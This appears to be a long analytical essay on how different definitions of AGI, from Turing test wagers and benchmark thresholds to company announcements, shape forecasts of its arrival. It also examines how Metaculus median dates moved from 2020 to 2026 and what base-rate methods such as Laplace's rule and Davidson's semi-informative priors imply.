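A judge in a conversation can raise any subject, so a single long Turing test could in principle cover as much as a set of separate tests. Manifold's *AGI When?* relies on this idea and resolves to the year in which an AI exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test".

As with the silver Turing test, the weakness is that a machine must also be good at acting. One trader on the market argued that no developer would train an AI to lie as well as the test requires.

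The words "capable of" create a different problem because they don't require anyone to hold a test. When another trader asked how anyone could know that present-day AI wouldn't already pass, the reply was that no tests seemed to be planned. Without a test, judges would have to imagine how one would go. The market's creator also described the criteria as a draft.

The bet between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, is far more specific. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes their version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each question four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most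 human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking is the harder condition. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the people, so each ranks the four candidates at random and calls the lowest one the machine. The computer's median rank is then 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 10/64, 22/64, 22/64 and 10/64. It always passes with a median of 3 or 4 and always fails with a median of 1. With a median of 2, it passes only 4 times in 22. The total is

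$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{4 + 22 + 10}{64} \approx 56\%$$

So even a perfect imitation of a person has only slightly better than even odds of passing one trial. Kurzweil and Kapor's general rules are very detailed and require at least three trials in a session, but they don't specify how many the computer must pass, which could decide the bet. With three trials, a perfect imitation has an 18% chance of success if it must pass all three, 59% if it must pass two and 92% if it must pass one. A committee with one member from each side and a third in the middle will have to settle how many passes are required.

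Barnett (2020) put this bet to Metaculus forecasters in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 they gave the computer an 85% chance of passing. That month, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, and the upper quartile was in October 2033. Linear interpolation between those dates gives about a 54% chance of a pass before 2030.

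A difference in difficulty seems unlikely to explain a 31-point gap. Different people answered the two questions, and some of the forecasts may be old. Kurzweil also has some extra chances to win the bet, because he can call for sessions before 2029 if he finds the money. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, doesn't have to hold more than two, though. Either man could also concede, which one Manifold trader thought was the most likely way for such questions to end. But according to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the foundation decides the bet, so an impressive result elsewhere wouldn't count.

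### Ten varied tasks

Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, used a list of ten tasks. In December 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes four of the tasks as things ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game. Two require an expert, including one to "Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases". The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

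A system that could do eight of these would have a much better claim to be general than one that passed the four tests of the weakly general AI question. The tasks have little in common, so training for one wouldn't help much with the others. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task.

They also count a task as done if it is feasible within that budget, even if nobody has tried it. This avoids a problem with Metaculus questions, which can stay open because nobody runs the tests. However, judges must then estimate what an untested system could do, and the bet gives them "broad discretion" and possibly months to decide.

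Brundage can miss at most two tasks and still win, so he needs AI to succeed at one or more of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks even if it succeeds at all the others. Honest judges are most likely to disagree about these three. A commenter on the bet thought they came close to requiring superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond any human's, and congratulated Marcus on a good deal.

Clarifying the task on proofs to remove such disagreements also narrowed it. The original wording was "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage clarified that a system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. Judges can now count successes, but the papers must build on existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics.

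If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, while Marcus risks only $2,000. In an ordinary bet at those odds, Brundage would need to be more than 91% confident. However, both men have promised to donate their money whoever wins, so the result determines only who chooses the charity. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. The difference is partly about how fast AI will improve and partly about how judges will interpret "Oscar-caliber", which a single probability can't separate.

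### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably closer to what most people care about than any of the tests above, but it is very hard to check. Someone would have to compare AI with people across most of the economy and decide whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, used a tighter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026): AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Slow progress in just one occupation could therefore delay the date by years. It also isn't obvious how to identify a 90th-percentile diplomat or therapist.

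A question writer could count the jobs that AI has taken over, since judges can look up employment statistics. That would measure adoption, which depends on regulation, cost and habit as well as on what AI can do. People would also argue about which jobs count as knowledge work and whether to include new jobs that AI creates.

Fortune (2026) reported that in March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. This would be much easier to observe because judges could agree on a company's value without much difficulty, though they might argue about how much help the AI had. But one successful company may owe a lot to luck, and a system could be very good at starting companies without being good at much else.

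### A score on a benchmark

Defining the milestone by a benchmark gives judges a number to use. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, asks whether, by the end of March 2027, AI agents will succeed at least half the time on programming tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The forecast is 90%. The evidence will come from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI systems, "and/or other publicly available evaluations". Two evaluations could disagree, and the question has no rule for choosing between them. If only METR's result counted, almost nobody could dispute the outcome.

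The score covers only software, and a system can reach the threshold while failing half of its tasks, a failure rate that would soon get an employee fired. The threshold is therefore a useful measure of progress in programming but a much weaker measure of general ability.

Question writers often add conditions to make a score more meaningful. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reproduces several from a bet that ran to the end of 2025. A result on the MATH dataset had to follow a "no-calculator rule", and a gold medal in mathematics counted only if the questions clearly weren't in the training data. Both conditions make the tests better measures of mathematical ability, but judges can disagree about whether they were met, as well as about the score.

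A broader approach is to combine many tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides cognition into ten components, based on a psychological theory of human abilities, and gives each a weight of 10%. It compares systems with the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. A system with full marks in nine components and none in the tenth would score 90%. The total doesn't show which component is missing, and whether the system is nearly an AGI depends on that. The general AI question avoids this problem on MMLU by setting a minimum score for every subject.

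### A company's own announcement

The easiest criterion to write lets the developer decide whether it has reached the milestone, with no test required. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces a Kalshi market's rule, which resolves Yes "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the end of 2029. In April 2026, traders put the chance of such an announcement at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

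A trader in this market is predicting what OpenAI will announce, which depends on legal and marketing decisions as well as on capability. Willison (2026) traces the history of a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that gave such an announcement legal consequences. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have had to verify the announcement, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. The clause was gone by the end of April 2026. Before then, an announcement could have started a dispute over valuable rights, but afterwards it was mostly a matter of publicity. The event that traders were forecasting had therefore changed, although the market's wording, "announces that they have attained AGI", still covered it.

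### September 2026 as a test case

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman gave his personal view that the company had reached AGI. He also suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as adding that "it might be about this model". A lenient judge could count these remarks as an announcement by OpenAI, but a strict one would object that Brockman was giving a personal opinion, so even this criterion, which requires no testing, is open to dispute.

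Three days later, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that he credited Astra and promised more of the chips that his company sells. He had first made such a statement in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). In September he didn't mention the $1 billion company. Fortune quoted Luria, an analyst, who called an AI-built company of that size "a hypothetical" until somebody sees one.

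Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on general AI, made the same point about both executives. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) then assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. For the Turing test, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also listed OpenAI's reported scores for Astra, which ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark to 41.4% on AutomationBench. Someone who chose a single benchmark after seeing those scores could make Astra look superhuman or mediocre.

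Forrester, a consultancy that sells advice on how to prepare for AGI, concluded that AGI had arrived but was "barely competent". It used criteria it had published in August 2025, which covered learning new skills, collaboration and building tools. Its analysts described Astra as "just barely over the thresholds" for two of the three. Setting the criteria in advance was good practice, but the thresholds are loose enough that another analyst could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

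It accused Marcus of moving the goalposts by appealing to the ten tasks after he had helped write *A Definition of AGI*. But the bet came before the paper, so the dates don't support this. Forrester's argument about difficulty is better. A well-educated adult usually can't write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so Marcus has endorsed two standards that differ greatly in difficulty.

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). Within days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had written the proof, and Astra had put it into a form a computer could check. This is close to the task on proofs but doesn't meet the requirement of 20 papers. The proof may also be a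 discovery of Nobel calibre, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so the judges would have to decide whether it counts as "scientific". The AGI Society noted that a more capable model than Astra had found the proof, which matters for any definition that requires one system to do everything.

ARC-AGI-3 received the most attention of the benchmarks. On this set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra needed fewer moves than most people. ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves. The higher score cost about $19,000 to achieve, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

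In the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the harness that preserved reasoning, it was already 98.4% at medium effort. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Astra reached 96.7% in the second harness even with the reasoning setting at "none".

Constantin's title goes too far. The second harness gave Astra its own earlier reasoning, so the model still had to work out each game. But Constantin was right to object to a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored with the standard harness. The standard score is better for comparing models, while Astra's 99.9% is probably a better guide to what it can do in a well-built product.

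If a forecasting question had asked whether any model would exceed 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, without naming a harness, one honest judge could have resolved it Yes and another No. Naming the standard harness would have prevented the dispute, but a model that could solve nearly every game when it kept its memory would then have counted as failing.

Even an undisputed score of 99.9% wouldn't have shown that Astra was an AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and explicitly declined to claim that Astra met this definition. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age (2026) that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence. He thinks "there will never be a single test" for AGI because of the word "general".

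### The forecasts side by side

The table shows how much the date depends on the definition. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two founders of Google DeepMind, each have their own definition. Legg's most recent figures come from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), and Hassabis's forecast comes from Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

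| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI: one system passes four tests | Metaculus | Median 3 September 2027 | 2026 |
| General AI: harder tests, including robotics | Metaculus | Median 4 April 2030 | February 2025 |
| Minimal AGI: cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | Shane Legg | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% | November 2026 |
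| AGI: human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Demis Hassabis | Within two to three years | 2026 |
| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Median 2050, if it happens this century | April–May 2026 |
| The same | Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Median 2047, if it happens this century | April–May 2026 |

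Some of these differences come from how forecasters define the milestone. Legg is the clearest example, because his two forecasts use different definitions but reflect the same view of progress. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that he expects "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

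The two Metaculus medians are two years and seven months apart, but this gap is a rougher measure of the definition's effect because the groups of forecasters were different and the general AI figure is much older than the weakly general one. The two forecasts are also compatible, since one person could expect a system to pass the four tests in 2027 and a robot to build the model Ferrari in 2030.

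Differences can also come from how a website summarises its forecasts. In April 2026, Manifold's copy of the general AI question, which has the same criteria, showed an expected date in 2036. This was six years later than Metaculus's date, but Manifold displays the mean, which a small chance of a very late date pulls well past the median. On *AGI When?*, a trader noticed that the page showed 2031 even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%.

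Other differences come from expectations about AI progress. The experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same months, so the definition can't explain the three-year gap between them. The gap between Legg and the panel is much larger. If minimal AGI arrived around 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, at least 13 years before either of the panel's medians. His definition is no easier to meet than theirs, since most professionals at the 90th percentile can't produce original scientific theories. The panel's dates also leave out the possibility that the milestone doesn't arrive this century, and including it would make them even later. However, the panel answered several months before the release of Astra, so part of the gap may exist because its members had not yet seen Astra.

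## How the predicted date moved from 2020 to 2026

The median forecast on Metaculus's weakly general AI question was about 2050 when the question opened. It reached January 2026 in early 2023, then moved later to June 2028 and earlier again to September 2027. The last reading dates from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so it does not reflect forecasters' reactions to that model.

The Decoder reported the predicted dates as of early 2020, early 2022 and early 2023. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), an Astral Codex Ten post, has the only early reading with quartiles. Another blog post, *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), records repeated checks of the date during 2022. The readings from 2025 onwards come from Metaculus itself.

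| Date of reading | Median | Middle half of the probability | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown | About 30 |
| Later in 2020 | 2033 | Unknown | About 13 |
| February 2021 | 2036 | 2029 to 2059 | About 15 |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Unknown | About 21 |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | Unknown | 9.8 |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | Unknown | 6.6 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | Unknown | 4.9 |
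| Early 2023 | January 2026 | Unknown | 2.8 |
| Early 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 1 September 2025 to 8 May 2029 | About 1.7 |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | 20 November 2025 to 4 December 2029 | 1.6 |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | 10 January 2026 to 19 May 2030 | 1.6 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Unknown | 2.0 |
| February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | Unknown | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 | 2.0 |
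| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | 1.1 |

### Which releases moved the date

OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in mid-2020 may explain why the median date moved from 2050 to 2033 that year. But the first median came from only about 20 forecasters, so a few newcomers could have had the same effect.

During 2021 the date drifted back into the 2040s for no clear reason, and the general AI question followed a similar path. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023), one commenter said that research in 2021 had gone about as well as believers in larger models expected, and could think of no event to explain why the trend seemed to reverse in December. Another replied that the data were too noisy to place the reversal in a particular month.

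The sharpest drop came in April 2022, when the date went from the 2040s to 2033 in about a week. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), also on Astral Codex Ten, linked it to the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper arguing that developers could get better models from the same computing power. The timing fits, but the post expressed doubt that these were bigger advances than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E. It also mentioned a very pessimistic essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, had just published on LessWrong, a forum popular with Metaculus's AI forecasters. The post raised the possibility of an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because those around them hold it.

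The number of forecasters also rose by about a quarter that month, from 284 to 354. If Metaculus weighted forecasts then as it does now, the newest 24 or so carried half of the total weight. On the afternoon of 19 April, the median moved from November to June 2032 in under three hours. No model came out in those hours, so the change probably came from a few people submitting forecasts.

The next large move, which brought the crowd's date forward by three years between 21 April and 19 June 2022, has a clearer cause. In May, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images and play Atari games. This mattered because the question requires one system to do everything. One forecaster, who had doubted that anybody would bother to combine language and games in one program, moved their prediction from 2034 to 2026 in response.

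ChatGPT, which made far more people aware of AI, seems to have moved the date much less. The median had already reached 2028 by the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and on 9 December it was 30 October 2027. The blogger who was checking the forecast concluded that ChatGPT had not changed it much. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the date was January 2026, 21 months earlier than in December. The timing is consistent with GPT-4 having caused this change, and so is its SAT score, which met the question's requirement.

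The date then moved later again. At one point before February 2025, when 1,531 people had forecast, the Metaculus median was 30 May 2027. By the time 1,581 people had forecast, it was 14 October 2026. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, probably caused that change. Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines* describes short timelines spreading through the AI world in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI announced these models. However, the first reading has no exact date, so the change can be only loosely matched to the announcements.

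The median moved more than nine months earlier between the June and July 2026 readings. The median for the general AI question also moved earlier, by more than two years, from February 2033 to November 2030. A general rise in expectations explains both changes better than Claude Opus 4.7 beating the video game Pokémon Red in May. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that result, which might have made the Atari test look easier, but the general AI question does not include a video game. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, but it is unclear whether the June reading came before or after that.

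### Later dates while models improved

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the median predicted date moved more than 16 months later. Over the same year, the leading score on a capability index from Epoch AI, a research group, rose from 147.5 to 162.5, as eight models in turn set a new high. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that progress over the 18 months to October 2026 was faster than almost everyone had expected. So the crowd's date moved later while most forecasters were underestimating AI progress.

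One explanation is that a single hard requirement can keep the question from resolving. Large improvements in mathematics and programming do not bring a forecaster's predicted date closer if the remaining doubt is about Montezuma's Revenge, the one test Mollick still counted as unmet in February 2026.

A forecaster could also expect a model to be capable of passing and still choose a later date, because somebody has to run the tests. Each capable model that is released without anyone trying them adds to the reason for expecting a delay. In 2022 a forecaster might have assumed that people would quickly test the first plausible candidate. By 2026 there had been several candidates, and nobody had published a complete attempt.

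The general AI question helps to separate these explanations from a wider loss of confidence. Its median also moved later in the first half of 2025, from April 2030 to July 2033, so an old video game was probably not the only cause of the delay then. From October 2025 to June 2026, however, it moved slightly earlier, from June to February 2033, while the weakly general AI question's median moved eight months later. Forecasters who had become more pessimistic about AI in general would have moved both dates later. The delay in that period looks specific to the easier question, as one would expect from a test that is hard to pass or that nobody runs.

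Even a few new forecasters can also affect the median. Between June and July 2025, the Metaculus median moved 84 days later, to 2 May 2027, while the number of forecasters rose by only 18, from 1,645 to 1,663. If nobody else had updated their forecast, those 18 would have held about a fifth of the total weight. We can't tell from the total number of forecasters whether experienced forecasters changed their minds or newcomers with different views joined.

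Old forecasts can make a median too early, because they keep probability on dates that have already passed. One example is Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), a question about when an AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes. In November 2025, the lower quartile was 26 April 2025, so a quarter of the probability was on dates at least six months in the past. Most forecasters had probably not returned to the question, though some may have thought that an overlooked result already qualified. Only one person had joined since May, and the median had slipped by three months, to 29 April 2026.

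When people replace such forecasts, the median moves later even without news. This probably matters less for the weakly general AI question, because the lower quartile was still in the future at every reading that includes one. None of these explanations accounts well for the six-month jump between September and October 2025, which matches no obvious event.

### How a deadline forecast should move

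A forecast can change without having been mistaken, and a past change doesn't mean it will keep moving in the same direction. Suppose someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening before a fixed deadline but expects, on average, to say 70% next month. They already have the information that justifies 70%, so they should say it now. A rational forecast for a fixed event therefore has no predictable drift, meaning that today's probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow.

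In March 2023, a commenter on Chris_Leong's post fitted a straight line to past medians for the general AI question. The median had been falling by 5.5 years per calendar year, and at that rate it would reach the current date on 9 October 2025. Using only the data from 2022 onwards, the rate was 16 years per year and the date was 31 October 2023. Another commenter pointed out that the choice of line can determine the conclusion in advance. Both dates have passed, and the crowd's median is still years away.

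Metaculus once asked people to forecast a forecast, which tests more directly whether they saw a move coming. Its question *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked what date for AGI top forecasters would give on that day. "Top forecasters" probably refers to a separate combined forecast that, according to *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), gives more weight to people with the best records. The crowd's median answer was May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040, and the result was June 2030. The crowd had given less than a 25% chance to a date that early. They hadn't foreseen the move, although some were also slow to react. The question stayed open until 26 April 2022, when the weakly general AI question had already dropped to about the start of 2032.

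A forecast can have no average drift and still move in a predictable direction most of the time. *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) credits this correction to Gregory Lewis, who argued that rational predictions often update predictably. Take an event with a 60% chance of happening within five years and the same chance in each year, which works out at 16.7%. After one year without the event, the probability for the remaining four years is 52%. The forecaster can be 83.3% sure of that decline. But the other 16.7% of the time the event happens and the forecast goes to 100%, so the average is

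$$0.833 \times 52\% + 0.167 \times 100\% \approx 60\%$$

Someone who sees only the years of decline might say this forecaster had been too optimistic all along, even though every forecast was right.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed how much total movement to expect. Square each change in the forecast and add the squares up until the answer is known. Since each change averages zero whatever came before it, the changes are uncorrelated, and the expected sum of their squares equals the expected square of the whole journey from *p* to the final answer of 1 or 0:

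$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If a forecast starts at 60%, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.24 on average by the time the question resolves. Each swing between 60% and 40% adds 0.04, so six swings reach 0.24 before anyone knows the answer. A forecaster whose squared changes add up to much more than this on average, over many questions, is reacting to noise.

To apply the rule here, the dates have to become probabilities for a fixed deadline. Drawing straight lines between the quartiles gives these approximate chances that a system qualifies before 2030:

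| Date of reading | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | 27% |
| June 2025 | 75% |
| September 2025 | 72% |
| June 2026 | 60% |
| July 2026 | 76% |

The squared changes add up to about 0.27, compared with the 0.20 expected for a forecast that starts at 27%. Nearly all of the total comes from the rise between 2021 and 2025. More frequent readings would probably increase the total, since the table leaves out the reversal in 2021 and 2022. The question is also still open, so the forecast will move further.

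That is above the average, but a single question can easily exceed it. When a rational forecaster reaches 76%, the event happens 76% of the time. The chance of rising from 27% to 76%, multiplied by 76%, therefore can't exceed 27%, so the chance of such a rise is at most 36%. A perfectly rational forecaster could see one about one time in three, so it is very weak evidence of irrationality.

The crowd's later change of mind is also less dramatic than the medians suggest, because the crowd was uncertain in 2021. It gave a 25% chance to dates up to 2029 and, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*, a 10% chance to dates more than a century away. The medians since late 2022 fall within the earliest quarter of that forecast.

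Another problem with testing the crowd this way is that the rule describes one person with consistent beliefs. In July 2026, 357 forecasters on another Metaculus question expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the crowd's date for the general AI question. Medians don't have to add up exactly, but it would be odd for one person to expect superintelligence before a system that can assemble a model car. When different people answer each question and new forecasters keep joining, the combined forecast can drift without any individual being irrational.

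### Why a median date recedes

A median date follows a different rule from a probability for a fixed deadline. Suppose the chance that a system qualifies in any given year, if none has yet, is always *h*. The median wait is the time *m* after which half of the probability has been used up:

$$(1-h)^m = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad m = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-h)}$$

Suppose *h*, the chance that a qualifying system arrives in a given year if none has arrived before, stays at 29.3%. The median wait is then two years. After a year without such a system, the median wait is still two years, so the predicted date is one year later. This can happen every year without the forecaster having made a mistake.

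The readings from October 2025, February 2026 and June 2026 match this pattern almost exactly, with a median two years away each time. The dates alone are equally consistent with a crowd that keeps predicting AGI too soon and with one that correctly estimated a 29% chance per year and then saw the more likely outcome, in which AGI did not arrive.

The crowd's forecast was more spread out than a constant chance over time would imply. With a constant chance and a two-year median, the quartiles would be about 10 months and four years away, but in June 2026 they were about five months and almost six years away. Combining forecasters who think a qualifying announcement is imminent with others who expect a long wait produces this wider spread. As time passes without a system, the first group's view loses credibility, and the median date should move later by more than a year each year.

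The September 2025 forecast allows a rough check. It put about 33% on dates before mid-June 2026. Someone who held that forecast, and then learned only that no system had qualified, would spread the remaining 67% over later dates. Their new median would be between February and May 2029, depending on how the curve runs between the quartiles. The crowd's actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028, at least seven months earlier. Their chance of a system before 2030 would fall from 72% to

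$$\frac{72 - 33}{100 - 33} \approx 58\%$$

The crowd's figure was 60%.

The passage of time alone accounts for the whole fall in the chance of arrival before 2030, and would have delayed the median by more than it actually moved. This doesn't require forecasters to have become more pessimistic about AI. The calculation assumes they were sure that no existing system qualified. Anyone who thought one might later be judged to have qualified should have moved their forecast less.

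The result is still a little surprising, because stronger models appeared during those nine months. A forecaster who thought capability was the main obstacle should have raised the probability of a date before 2030 with each one, but the crowd's forecast barely rose above the no-news figure. The sequence of dates fits two explanations. Forecasters may have judged, reasonably, that better models did little to get anyone to run the four tests, or they may have underestimated the models.

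## Base rates for the arrival of general AI

Forecasters often start with a base rate, the share of similar cases in which an event happened, before they look at the details of a case. Base rates are easy to calculate for common events. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down next year by counting past fires in similar houses. There are no past arrivals of general AI to count, so a forecaster has to choose a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble this one in some respect.

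The base rate for general AI arriving by the end of 2026 depends on the set of past cases chosen for comparison. One set is the decades of research that have not produced general AI, and another is past predictions of its arrival, which have often been wrong. A third is the thousands of other forecasting questions with deadlines. The fourth is earlier tests like those used in the 2026 question, which AI has often ended up passing. These four sets give starting probabilities from about 0.1% to more than 50%.

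### Years of trying without success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His method also works for something that has failed every time. Treat each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing general AI, and assume at the outset that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row, averaged over all those values, is

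$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

By the same formula, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that the next *m* years all fail, given that *n* years already have. The chance of at least one success in those *m* years is what remains:

$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Historians usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gives 70 years without general AI by the start of 2026. A forecaster could also start counting in 2012, when a neural network's win in an image-recognition contest set off the current wave of research. A third option is 2020, when Aguirre wrote down his four tests, because nobody was trying to pass them as a set before then.

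| Start of the count | Failed years before 2026 | Chance during 2026 | Chance within ten years | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 12% | End of 2096 |
| 2012 | 14 | 6% | 40% | End of 2040 |
| 2020 | 6 | 13% | 59% | End of 2032 |

All three rows use the same rule and the same fact, that nobody has built general AI yet. The start date alone changes the estimate for 2026 by a factor of nine.

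After *n* years of failure, the median wait under Laplace's rule is *n* + 1 years. Each further year of failure therefore adds a year to the wait and moves the median date back by two years. A forecaster who is certain of the yearly chance moves the date back by only one year, as in the earlier 29% example. Laplace's rule gives a longer delay because each failure is also evidence that the problem is hard.

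### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to fix this calculation. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and that nobody has built AGI.

He first applied Laplace's rule unmodified and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He then pointed out that, at the start of research, the rule gives a 50% chance of success within one year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecaster who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after decades of failure.

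Davidson's version has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. In Laplace's rule it is 50%.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance. These are imaginary observations made before the start, and the fewer there are, the more each real failure counts.
- The start date determines which failures count.
- The trial definition is the amount of effort that makes up one trial, such as a calendar year, a given percentage increase in total researcher-years, or a given increase in computing power.

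With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next *m* trials becomes

$$\frac{m}{n+m+N-1}$$

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. To choose a better value, Davidson looked at narrower groups within the reference class. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and scientific goals that researchers had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusted for the fact that he had picked successes. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society. The best data came from notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year, but he thought they were the least like AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

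A first-trial probability of 1/300 and a 1956 start give about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, a fifth of Laplace's figure. For 2026 alone, the formula gives 1/370, or 0.27%. Seventy years without AGI lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, so the low estimate comes almost entirely from Davidson's initial judgement that AGI would be hard.

The estimate is higher if a trial is a unit of research effort, because he expected effort to grow quickly, so many trials would fall before 2036. The central estimate rises to 8% if trials are measured in researcher-years and 15% if they are measured in computing power. His overall estimate gives 30% weight to each of these two methods, 30% to calendar years, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This yields a probability of 8% by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

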